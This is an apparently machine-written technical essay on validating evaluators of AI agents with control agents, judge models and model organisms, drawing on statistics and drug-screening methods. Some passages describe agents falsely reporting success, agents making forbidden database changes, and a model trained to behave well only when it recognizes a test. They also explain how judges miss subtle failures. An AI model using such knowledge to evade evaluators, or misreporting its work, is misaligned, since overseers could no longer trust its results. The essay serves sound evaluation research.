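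Even a paired comparison cannot detect small gaps on a small benchmark. If each candidate attempts each task once, only the tasks on which their results differ help to rank them. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates that at least six tasks must differ, all in favour of the same candidate, before the standard exact test can reject chance at the 5% level. With five, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 6.25%. On 50 tasks, the gap must therefore be at least 12 percentage points, and the candidates' 10-point gap would fail the test even if every difference favoured the same candidate. Usually each candidate does better on some tasks, so the gap must be larger still. In simulations for 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, 80% power required a gap of 20.7 points.

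Repeating tasks adds less information than it seems to. Suppose the company gets its 50 runs by giving each assistant ten tasks five times. An assistant that leaks on a task once is more likely to leak on it again, so the five runs partly repeat one another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* runs per task, *N* runs are worth about

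*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, the company's 50 runs are worth 28, and the margin on the candidates' gap grows from 0.14 to 0.19.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with 864 runs per condition. It assumes a correlation of about 0.2, so it counts these as 400 to 550 independent runs. The calculation gives a smallest detectable effect of 8 to 10 points, while an earlier draft had put it at 4 to 5.

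A scripted control takes the same actions each time, and a rule-based evaluator gives the same actions the same verdict. Repeats are therefore perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), and five give no more information than one. The company should run its scripted controls once on as many different tasks as it can, and use repeats only for models and judge models, whose behaviour varies.

Different tasks can also depend on one another if developers made them from the same template. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) treats all runs that share a transformed test case as one cluster. It then uses a bootstrap, drawing whole clusters at random with replacement and recalculating the gap 10,000 times. The spread of these gaps gives the interval. In *OpenGameEval*, however, clustering tasks by game world hardly changed the margins, because tasks set in the same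 world were no more alike than any others.

### A measure from drug screening

Laboratories that screen thousands of compounds summarize the separation between their controls with the Z′-factor:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ<sub>1</sub> + σ<sub>2</sub>) / |μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>|.

Here μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> are the two controls' average readings, and σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> are their standard deviations. Z′ is the fraction of the gap that remains after subtracting three standard deviations for each control. *High-throughput assays to identify archaea-targeting nitrification inhibitors* gives the usual interpretation. A value of 1 is perfect, a value of 0.5 or more is good enough for screening, and a value below 0 means the controls' readings overlap too much for the assay to be useful.

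The office evaluator scores poorly on this measure if each verdict counts as a reading. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.24, so Z′ = 1 − 3 × 0.54/0.84 = −0.92, even though more than nine in ten verdicts on the controls are right. Every verdict is either 0 or 1, so a wrong one is as far from the right value as possible. An evaluator with equal error rates on both controls would reach 0.5 only if it were wrong in fewer than about seven runs in 1,000.

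The company could instead treat the average of 50 runs as one reading. That divides the standard deviations by √50 and raises Z′ to 0.73. *A small-molecule Skp1 inhibitor elicits cell death by p53-dependent mechanism* reports the same value for a laboratory assay, from four measurements of each control. With 200 runs per reading, the company's Z′ would be 0.86. The evaluator makes the same mistakes in all three calculations, so a benchmark that reports Z′ must also report how many runs each reading averages. Z′ is better suited to a judge model that scores runs from 1 to 10, since its scores can vary a little without being wrong.

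Z′ also depends on the choice of control. *A high-throughput screen identifies inhibitors of the interaction* compared one positive control with three negative ones and got values from 0.725 to 0.846, using a version of Z′ less affected by outliers. A more basic limitation is that screening is meant to find the few compounds that differ greatly from the rest, whereas the company's candidates, with flag rates of 10% and 20%, are both close to the compliant agent. A good Z′ doesn't mean that anyone can tell the two candidates apart.

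### What evaluator errors do to a gap

The formula for the gap between a model organism and the unaltered model applies to any two agents. With true failure rate *p*, sensitivity *S* and specificity *C*, so that the false-alarm rate is 1 − *C*, an agent's measured rate is

measured rate = *Sp* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *p*) = (*S* + *C* − 1) × *p* + (1 − *C*).

For two models with the same *S* and *C*, this gives

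measured gap = (*S* + *C* − 1) × true gap.

The gap between the leaking and compliant assistants estimates *S* + *C* − 1, since their true rates are 1 and 0. The company's gap was 0.84, so a true difference of 10 points between two models should appear as 8.4 points if the evaluator makes the same errors on the models as on the controls.

*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online work, published counts that can be used to calculate the factor by which its judge's errors shrink a true gap. The judge flagged 428 of 472 answers with planted faults, such as a swapped citation, and 14 of 120 unaltered answers. If the unaltered answers were all sound, the factor is 0.907 − 0.117 = 0.79. The number of runs needed to detect a given true gap is proportional to the inverse square of this factor, so this judge would require about 1.6 times as many runs as a perfect one.

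False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Solving the formula for *p* gives

*p* = (measured rate − (1 − *C*)) / (*S* + *C* − 1).

Correcting the candidates' measured rates of 10% and 20% gives true rates of about 5% and 17%. More than half of the safer candidate's flags are probably false alarms, and the other candidate leaks more than three times as often, although its measured rate is only twice as high. But the correction adds no evidence about which candidate is safer, because it divides both the difference between the candidates and its margin of error by 0.84. The difference becomes 0.12, with a margin of at least 0.17.

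Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. (The paper counts a correct answer as the positive result, so its sensitivity corresponds to specificity here.) It also derives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one simulation, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Intervals based on its raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

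Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled, and work out how to divide the labelling between good and bad answers. Control agents supply known labels without human labelling, but the company still has to decide how often to run each one. For a candidate with a measured rate of 10%, Lee and colleagues' approximate rule gives about seven compliant runs for every leaking one, because an error in the false-alarm rate affects the 90% or more of the candidate's runs that are clean, while an error in the sensitivity affects only the rest.

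An evaluator can therefore have a high factor and still greatly overstate the failure rate. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which measures how serious models' mistakes are, a pair of judges and an expert rated the same 100 answers. At one threshold for a severe mistake, the judges had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.91, so the factor was 0.91. Yet they flagged about five times as many answers as the expert did. The published rates imply that only two of the 100 answers were severe mistakes, so the sensitivity was estimated from two cases. Judges that missed half of all severe mistakes would still catch both a quarter of the time.

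In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a rule-based scorer found information leaks in 39.3% of cases and a judge model found them in 4.4%. The paper attributes most of the difference to the scoring. An agent that never leaked would have shown how much of the 39.3% was false alarms.

A large gap also shows only that the evaluator responds to something that differs between the controls. The scorer that Zhang and colleagues tested penalized a contradictory self-report but not invented records, and more runs with the contradictory report would not have revealed that it missed invented records. Sensitivity can also vary with the kind of failure, so the company's 0.84 applies to leaks like the one in its script.

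### Controls that fail part of the time

The company can also combine its two scripts into graded controls, each of which leaks on a chosen share of tasks and behaves well on the rest. The table shows the flag rates the formula predicts for the company's evaluator (*S* = 0.90, *C* = 0.94) and for a more lenient one (*S* = 0.60, *C* = 0.99).

| Tasks with a leak | Company's evaluator flags | Lenient evaluator flags |
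|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 27.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

If the company plots the measured rate against the true rate, the points should lie near a straight line. The slope estimates *S* + *C* − 1, and the intercept, where the true rate is zero, estimates 1 − *C*. The lenient evaluator's line has a slope of 0.59 and an intercept of 1%. The lenient evaluator would score a safe assistant more accurately than the company's evaluator would, but it would shrink differences between assistants more.

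This calculation assumes that the evaluator's error rates are the same at every level. They should be if it scores each run separately and the company chooses the leaking tasks at random. The middle levels then add little to what the two ends show. They are more useful for finding faults that depend on the mix of runs. A judge that reads several runs together might become stricter or more lenient as the share of leaks rises, which would bend the line. The line would also bend if a program changed the verdicts when combining them, for example by capping the number of violations it counts.

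Graded model organisms would be harder to plot, because a model told to leak in a quarter of its tasks might leak in a tenth or half of them.

### When errors differ between models

Even a perfectly straight line doesn't show that the evaluator treats two real models alike. Suppose both candidates leak in 5% of runs and the evaluator catches 90% of the leaks, but its false-alarm rate is 6% for one candidate and 12% for the other, which has a chattier style. The measured rates would be about 10% and 16%, and the company would prefer the first candidate even though both leak equally often.

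Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more serious case when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but a judge model, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's *S* + *C* − 1, or Youden's *J*, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which was too wide to be useful.

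An error that large is unlikely with the office evaluator's *J* of 0.84, because a mismatch in error rates distorts the shared correction in proportion to 1/*J*, as Fiedler shows. But he also found a misleading result in mathematics, where the judge's *J* was moderate for both models and the difference in *J* could have been chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. He recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with their intervals, as well as the difference in *J* between the models, and making a weaker claim when these look bad.

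*ERRORQUAKE* reports rates of excessive flagging that range from 15% to 55% by model, so it has only a weak case for arguing that its ranking of models is safe because excessive flagging is not specific to particular models. The office company could check for such differences by having people label a sample of each candidate's runs, including some that the evaluator didn't flag.

### Why the controls belong in the same batch

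The evaluator's error rates can also change from one week to the next. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested differently trained versions of a model in scenarios where it could let someone die or steal data. The rates for two versions differed by 0.083 when tested on separate occasions, but by 0.002 when tested in the same session. This is only one example, and chance could explain part of the change, since each rate came from about 300 runs per type of scenario. But a developer who had compared the separate results might have credited the training with an improvement that didn't exist.

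Separately, an earlier judge, GPT-4.1, had flagged about twice as many lethal choices as it should have. Testing the versions together would not have fixed this, because the judge overcounted more for some versions than for others. De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the judge and scored all the reported results with the new one. When they can't test every version in one session, they include the original model in each batch and combine batches only if its score agrees with earlier measurements.

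Laboratories do something similar on each plate of samples. *Repositioning approved drugs for the treatment of problematic cancers* put controls in the first and last columns of every plate and calculated Z′ for each plate separately. In one example data set in *Analysis of cell-based RNAi screens*, four plates had much lower typical readings than the others. A new batch of reagents can cause such a shift, and researchers can partly correct for it by adjusting each plate's readings to a common level.

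Changing the simulated customer in an agent benchmark can shift the results, as a new batch of reagents can in a laboratory test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites tests on τ-bench in which changing the model that played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 points. The company should therefore use the same simulated customer for its controls and its candidates.

Testing the same model repeatedly shows how much its score varies by chance. De la Fuente and Conmy used Bloom to test one trained model three times on the same 36 scenarios, and the standard deviation of its average score across the tests was about 0.2 on the 10-point scale. With that much noise, two tests of the same model could differ by 0.6, though three tests give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

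Small changes in the evaluator are hard to detect with new runs of the controls. The company would need about 730 independent runs of the compliant assistant in each batch to notice that the false-alarm rate had risen from 6% to 10%. It can detect such a change more easily by storing the controls' trajectories and having the evaluator score the same ones with every batch. Any difference in the verdicts must then come from the evaluator. The company still needs some new runs, because rescoring stored ones can't detect a change in the mail server or the simulated customer.

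## What goes wrong when a metric is calibrated only against artificial failures?

The office company's evaluator caught 90% of the leaks in its control runs, and each of those leaks was an email containing a customer's whole record. A real assistant may leak less obviously, for example by confirming to a supplier that someone is a customer, or by replying without deleting an old thread that contains someone's address. The company can't say what share of these leaks its evaluator would catch, because its script never produces one.

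Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests, as David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out in 1978. Suppose researchers try a blood test for cancer on patients with advanced tumours and on healthy volunteers. The test may look nearly perfect, because a large tumour releases plenty of the substance it measures. Doctors then use it on people with vague symptoms. Some have small tumours, which the test misses, and others have different illnesses that raise the level of the same substance. The test's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on which patients take it, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect.

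### How a worse model can look safer

Suppose the company buys a better evaluator, which flags only 5% of clean runs. It catches 95% of blatant failures but only 40% of subtle ones. The company has tested the evaluator only on controls that fail blatantly, so it believes the sensitivity is 0.95 for all failures. Model A fails blatantly in 10% of its runs, and model B fails subtly in 20%.

| Share of all runs | Model A | Model B |
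|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10% | 20% |
| Real failures that the evaluator flags | 9.5% | 8% |
| Clean runs that the evaluator flags | 4.5% | 4% |
| Measured failure rate | 14% | 12% |
| Rate after correction with the controls' error rates | 10% | 7.8% |

Model B fails twice as often as model A but looks safer. Correcting for the evaluator's errors makes the mistake worse, because the correction assumes that the evaluator also caught 95% of B's failures. The corrected failure rate is right for A but less than half the true rate for B.

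Collecting more data doesn't help either. With about 4,500 runs of each model, the company would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

In this example, the evaluator flags 5% + 0.90 × *f* of A's runs and 5% + 0.35 × *f* of B's, where *f* is each model's true failure rate. So B looks safer as long as it fails less than about 2.6 times as often as A (0.90/0.35). Comparing two versions of one model can mislead in the same way. If extra training removes the blatant failures and leaves the subtle ones, or turns some blatant failures into subtle ones, the score will improve more than the behaviour does.

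### The same judge on planted and natural failures

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured a fall in sensitivity almost as large as one from 0.95 to 0.40. The test used a simulated customer-support desk and a scripted agent that always follows the procedure. A program made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, by planting a single fault in a copy of a correct run. In one kind, the early stop, the agent sends the customer a holding message and ends the run before acting on the request. A judge model with 14 billion parameters, told to check every step, flagged 44 of the 50 early stops.

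Mohammadi then let the same model drive the agent for 60 runs. A rule-based checker found 13 failures, all of them early stops in cases that the agent should have passed to a person. The judge flagged 6 of the 13. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as though it had resolved the case, a pattern that none of the planted early stops showed.

Thirteen failures give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%. Even 75% is below the 88% for planted early stops. The model was also judging its own work, which may have made it more lenient. Mohammadi presents the comparison as descriptive only.

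Even the choice between two versions of the judge might have been different if it had been based on natural failures. One version read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the other checked every step. On planted faults, after subtracting how often each version flagged the same runs without the fault, the reply-only version scored 0.16 and the step-checking version scored 0.83. On the agent's own runs, the reply-only version flagged 11 of the 13 failures and 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step-checking version flagged 6 and 4. The same kind of subtraction gives 0.46 for the reply-only version and 0.38 for the step-checking version, but there are too few runs to tell which is better. The checker can't detect two of the six kinds of fault, so some of the 47 may have been faulty too.

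### Cues that come from making the failure

Artificial failures can also differ from compliant runs in ways that come from how they were made. If the company creates its leaking script by adding one step to the compliant script, every leaking run is one step longer than the matching compliant run, and an evaluator could tell them apart by counting steps. Anyone who adjusts a judge's instructions until it separates the controls, or trains a classifier on them, may end up with an evaluator that detects the extra step instead of the leak.

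Mohammadi's planted faults contain a cue like this. In 75 of the 300, the agent refunded the full price of an order, but its reply states the amount the customer was entitled to. When a model drove the agent, all 20 of its replies about refunds gave the amount it had actually refunded. One version of the judge also caught all 25 faulty refunds without this mismatch, so it didn't need the cue for those. But all 50 refunds for the wrong amount have the mismatch, so in those cases nobody can tell whether the judge noticed the wrong amount or only the inconsistent reply.

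*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that natural failures can have misleading cues as well. It studied methods for identifying the step at which a run went wrong. On its data, a rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of its τ-bench failures, the agent had given up, so no single step was the mistake. By convention, the label went on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. When a replay could confirm that a particular step had ruined the run, the rule did little better than guessing.

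They also tested ways of detecting that a run had failed, and measured them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Transcript length alone reached 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked for longer before giving up, but only 0.456 on retail tasks, because the failing runs there were slightly shorter. A detector tuned on the airline tasks could have ended up scoring long runs as likely failures, which would not work on the retail tasks.

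A cue can come from the simulated customer. One of their detectors measured how far a run's text was from that of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a smaller open model did. The AUROC of a detector based on the agent's internal activity hardly changed, from 0.781 to 0.810.

### A threshold set between two extremes

A judge that scores runs from 1 to 10 needs a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a failure. If the compliant assistant always scores 1 or 2 and the leaking one always scores 9 or 10, any threshold from 3 to 9 separates them, so the company can't use the controls to choose among those thresholds.

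The choice of threshold matters once the judge scores real candidates. Suppose subtle leaks score from 4 to 7, and clumsy but harmless runs score from 3 to 5. A threshold of 4 would catch every subtle leak but also flag many harmless runs, while a threshold of 8 would miss all the subtle leaks. The company would get very different failure rates from these two thresholds, although both gave perfect results on the controls. Judges may also be least reliable in this middle range, since Bloom's judge agreed with people most on low and high scores.

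Moving the threshold helps only if the judge tends to score failures above clean runs. AUROC measures this without depending on a threshold. If AUROC is high, a good threshold probably exists and the company has to find it, but if it is close to 0.5, no threshold will work well.

### Do planted software faults predict real ones?

Software engineers have also tried to settle whether the small changes they make to a program's code in mutation testing represent real faults. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) names two assumptions that connect the two. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults are small too. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests that detect simple faults will also detect more complicated ones.

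Blatant control agents reverse the reasoning behind mutation testing, which plants small faults on the theory that a test sensitive enough to find them will also find big ones. The office company planted a big leak, and finding it is little evidence that small ones would be found. So even if both hypotheses are true of software, they support using subtle controls rather than the blatant ones the company wrote.

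Just and colleagues found in 2014 that sets of tests which detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews this research and reports that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. Faults planted by hand could make the tests look worse than they were, so hand-made faults can be harder to detect than real ones, which is the opposite of the spectrum effect. Chen's 21 faulty evaluators were also hand-made, so the share that the eight checks caught could overestimate or underestimate the share of real faults they would catch.

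According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), Papadakis and colleagues later found, across a large collection of faults, that the correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults became weak once they controlled for the number of tests. A larger set of tests catches more faults of every kind, so both detection rates can rise together even if neither is much use for predicting the other.

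*Oracles That Cannot Fail* still uses mutants, but mainly to compare test designs on the same mutants with the same number of tests. It argues that the objection is much weaker against such comparisons than against an overall detection rate. For agent evaluators, this would mean using planted failures to decide which of two judges is better, but not to estimate what share of real failures either would catch. Even the comparison calls for caution, because Mohammadi's two judges differed widely on planted faults but not on the agent's own runs.

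### How realistic are model organisms?

A model organism writes its own messages, so its failures ought to look more natural than a script's, but whether they do depends on how researchers made it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier works that used model organisms. All 11 reported how often the organisms showed the planted behaviour, but none fully reported whether the organisms could still chat as well as the original model.

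Besides checking an organism's knowledge, chat quality, reasoning and internal activity, they want it to show the planted behaviour reliably in the situations meant to trigger it, and not in others.

To test whether the reasoning looks natural, they gave a judge model worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked which of the two models had written each one. If the judge can only guess, training hasn't visibly changed the reasoning. On a scale where 100% means the judge can't tell the models apart, the 80 published organisms they tested averaged 46.7%. An evaluator could therefore recognize many of these organisms by their style, even on problems unrelated to the planted behaviour.

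Trying to remove one telltale sign from a model organism can introduce another. When Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the training, the organisms' reasoning became easier to recognize in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the organisms' reasoning came as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% of the original model's.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They trained 61 model organisms from two small open models by seven methods. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines. They adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so that a stronger quirk couldn't explain why one organism was easier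 to detect than another.

Szablewski and colleagues then tried to discover the quirks with four tools that read a model's internal activity. How well the tools worked varied widely with the training method. Standard organisms learn their quirk in a separate round of training after the model is finished. When the researchers used a more realistic method, mixing the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's own training, the quirk was often harder to detect. It was generally much harder still to detect in organisms trained to imitate another organism's replies. They conclude that their results cast substantial doubt on whether current organisms are good stand-ins for natural bad behaviour.

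The study's conclusion concerns tools that look inside a model. The study is weak evidence about judges that read transcripts, because they see only the behaviour, which the experiment deliberately kept equal. A company that plans to monitor its assistant's internal activity has more reason to worry.

Unrealistic organisms don't always make detection too easy, though. Wang and colleagues ran one of these tools, the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words, on 19 of the same organisms. It revealed more about the quirk in organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In organisms they trained to have biases about patients, a similar tool revealed more about a racial bias in those with better medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in those with better chat quality. These are only correlations, but they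 are enough to show that detection rates on damaged organisms aren't always too high.

### How judges do on natural failures

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied failures that nobody had planted, using 9,876 published τ²-bench trajectories in which agents built on eight model families served airline, retail and telecom customers. Agents failed in 1,730 of these trajectories, including 616 cases of what Advani calls false success, where the agent told the customer that it had done something, such as paying a refund, when it hadn't.

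Five judge models each read a sample of 295 trajectories under five sets of instructions. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, and the best, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the conversation without the agent's final message. Giving it the full task specification did not help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites the 0.65 figure as a result about failed episodes in general, but it applies only to false successes, and the judges read only the sample.

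Confident language seems to have misled the judges. They rated runs in which the agent admitted defeat as more likely failures than runs in which it falsely claimed success, although both kinds of run had failed. An agent that admits defeat is a natural example of a blatant failure, but a developer who tested a judge only on such runs would probably have found that it worked well.

Advani found the same problem outside chat, testing three judges on AppWorld, where agents write code and report success by setting a field in a database. The judges read only the list of calls the agents had made, and had to separate false successes from failures that the agents had reported honestly. The best AUROC was 0.54. Here the judges seemed to treat a long, complicated list of calls as a sign of success.

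Naagarajan and Streif got a similar result with a judge based on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It called 99% of their τ-bench runs failures. Only 64 of the 660 runs had succeeded, so a judge that called every run a failure would have been right about 90% of the time. When they ranked the runs by the judge's probability of failure, its AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing.

The failures closest to a safety violation are in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, where two people labelled 120 τ²-bench episodes by hand. In 11, the agent changed the database in a way the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking it should have left alone. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version, and a stronger judge passed six. The stronger judge caught all 11 when its prompt included the policy document, but it then also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple rule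 caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. The rule needs the benchmark's answer key, so a company couldn't use it with real customers.

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) reports results that seem more encouraging, but every run in the study had failed. A judge found a problem in all 44 runs from one source and in 24 of 29 from τ-bench's retail tasks. A judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Mohammadi tested a smaller judge that flagged 397 of 400 trajectories, including all 100 clean ones.

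These studies show that judges often miss natural failures, but most of the results don't show that the same judges would have looked better if tested on planted failures. Of these studies, only Mohammadi's tested one judge on both kinds of failure.

### Why researchers still use artificial failures

Researchers know the right verdict on a failure they planted, but labels for natural failures contain mistakes. Advani identified false successes by searching the agent's last message for certain phrases, and people who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 91.5% of them. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 natural failures and could confirm which step caused the failure in only 66.

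Natural failures are also scarce. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent will continue an unsafe plan that another agent has started. The agents they tested did harm in only 0% to 5% of runs on ordinary tasks, so they had a model with weakened refusals write the unsafe histories. Sixty attempts produced a usable history for each of their 20 scenarios. If the office assistant leaks in 1% of its runs, people would have to read about 5,000 transcripts to find 50 natural leaks.

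A planted failure can also be compared with a clean run, which is the same run without the fault. Mohammadi used this comparison to show that a high detection rate can be meaningless. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged, so the judge that read only the request and the reply couldn't detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of each of these kinds, but it flagged the clean runs at the same rates. Nobody could make this comparison with natural failures, because they have no matching clean run.

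Blatant failures are useful even when they are unrealistic. If an evaluator passes an assistant that emails out whole customer records, the company can reject the evaluator without studying any subtle leaks. This holds only if the planted failure is easier to notice than the natural ones. The software studies found that hand-made faults can be harder to detect than real ones, so an evaluator that misses a planted failure might still do well in practice.

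### Subtler controls and fewer cues

The company could write leaks at several levels, such as a whole record in an email, one account number in a long message, and a confirmation that a certain person is a customer. It would need to check that the subtlest leaks still break the rule, and then report the evaluator's sensitivity at each level. In the example with models A and B, the sensitivity would range from 0.40 to 0.95, depending on the leak. Model A's measured 14% could then mean a true rate from 10% to 26%, and model B's 12% could mean 8% to 20%. The company would at least know that it couldn't rank the two models.

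The wording of a control can matter as much as its subtlety. For one type of fault, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply. The step-checking judge flagged an apology with a voucher all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three promises in only one of 42 runs. If the benchmark had used only the voucher sentence, the judge's measured sensitivity would have been perfect.

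Developers can also remove cues. Wu and colleagues rejected any unsafe history that contained what they call construction cues, such as a statement that the benchmark had intercepted the action. Each history ends with a harmful tool call that has not yet run. The agent software normally fills in a failed result for such a call, which might have revealed the set-up, so they turned that feature off. However, one model wrote all the histories, so its style may still be a cue. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that messages between real agents may differ from theirs in format, content and authority.

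Developers can't think of every cue, but they can measure how well simple ones work on their own. Naagarajan and Streif score several rules that ignore the content of a run, such as always naming the last step, and credit a method only for the margin by which it beats the best of these rules. After this correction, the methods they tested had no advantage on runs in which the agent gave up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data. The office company could check whether the number of steps alone separates its controls. If it does, the compliant script could send a harmless extra email wherever the leaking script sends the record.

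### Testing on kinds of failure that the developers didn't use

A developer who improves a judge by studying email leaks should test it on other kinds of leaks, such as those through attachments or meeting invitations. Advani's results show how much testing on a different kind of data can lower a score. Besides testing judges, Advani trained simple detectors to recognize false success from the words and short phrases in τ²-bench trajectories. The table shows how one detector performed on different kinds of new data.

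| What was new to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the individual runs | 0.940 |
| The family of models behind the agent | 0.913 |
| The tasks | 0.825 |
| The domain (trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse) | 0.665 |

The detector was much better than the judges within a familiar domain, but much of what it had learned was that domain's vocabulary. A developer who had tested it only on randomly held-out runs would have expected 0.94 in every domain. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, a similar detector recovered to 0.79–0.83.

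Negative-control agents can test an evaluator only on kinds of failure that someone has thought of. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test is also hard to imitate, and a control that fails in every run can't represent one. For example, in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt made clear that it was a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied this.

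### Labelling natural failures by hand

The most direct repair is to have people label real runs, which can take fewer labels than expected. Suppose the company has 1,000 runs each of models A and B. The evaluator leaves 860 of A's runs unflagged, of which about five are failures, and 880 of B's, of which about 120 are failures. Someone who reads 100 unflagged runs from each model should find about 14 failures by B and probably none or one by A.

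If the company also has 50 flagged runs from each model labelled, it can estimate the true failure rates. About two-thirds of each model's flagged runs will be real failures. Adding the flagged and unflagged failures gives a failure rate of about 10% for A and 20% for B, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points on the difference. So 150 labels per model would probably be enough to correct the ranking, while thousands of extra unlabelled runs would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

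The readers must be able to recognize a subtle leak, and they shouldn't know which runs the evaluator flagged. The method becomes expensive when failures are rare. If B failed subtly in only 2% of its runs, 100 unflagged runs would contain about one failure. The company would have to pay for thousands of labels or rely on the subtlest leaks it could plant.

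## Which reference agents should a benchmark run, and how should it report them?

A benchmark needs agents that should pass as well as agents that should fail. An evaluator that fails every run will correctly fail every negative-control agent, so a developer who ran only negative controls would conclude that the evaluator worked. The early evaluator in *CatchBench* gave every method zero, and only a reference with a known correct score revealed the bug.

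Evaluators reject good work often enough to matter. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop programs. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the evaluator had rejected it. In seven more, the task was impossible or the environment had broken down. For example, OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, asked for a battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. In total, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

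A compliant agent would have exposed the impossible tasks, because it would have failed them too. It would have exposed the wrongly rejected work only if it had solved the task the same way. In 8 of the 57 OSWorld runs, the evaluator rejected a valid alternative solution, and a reference agent that followed the developers' solution would have passed. A benchmark should therefore include a second compliant agent that solves each task correctly in a different way. The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how often these evaluators pass bad work.

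### Vacuous passes

An agent can also pass a safety test because it could never have broken the rule. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass vacuous when the feature being tested never ran. In this benchmark, a language model writes a complete harness for coding agents from a specification. The benchmark then runs 328 tests on the harness, using a mock model that follows a fixed script.

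One rule in the specification forbids the harness's file tools from reading anything outside the agent's workspace folder. Ge and colleagues test this by putting a symlink (a file that redirects to another location) in the workspace and pointing it at a file outside. The mock model then calls the harness's read tool on the link. The harness passes if the outside file's text doesn't appear in what it sends back to the model. The mock model is in effect a scripted violator, since it attempts the forbidden read every time. But a harness whose read tool can't open any file would also pass.

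Ge and colleagues rule this out with three kinds of positive control:

- A channel control reads an ordinary file with the read tool. If the text doesn't reach the model, the test is looking in a place where file contents never appear.
- A same-form control opens the same link from the command line, which the rule doesn't cover. If the outside text doesn't appear, the harness couldn't have reached that file anyway.
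- A reverse control uses the read tool on a link to a file inside the workspace. If that fails, the harness may be refusing all links instead of recognizing the forbidden one.

These controls are extra tests of the harness under evaluation, not separate reference agents. Of the 328 tests, 130 have at least one control. If a control fails, every test that depends on it counts as a failure, even if that test passed.

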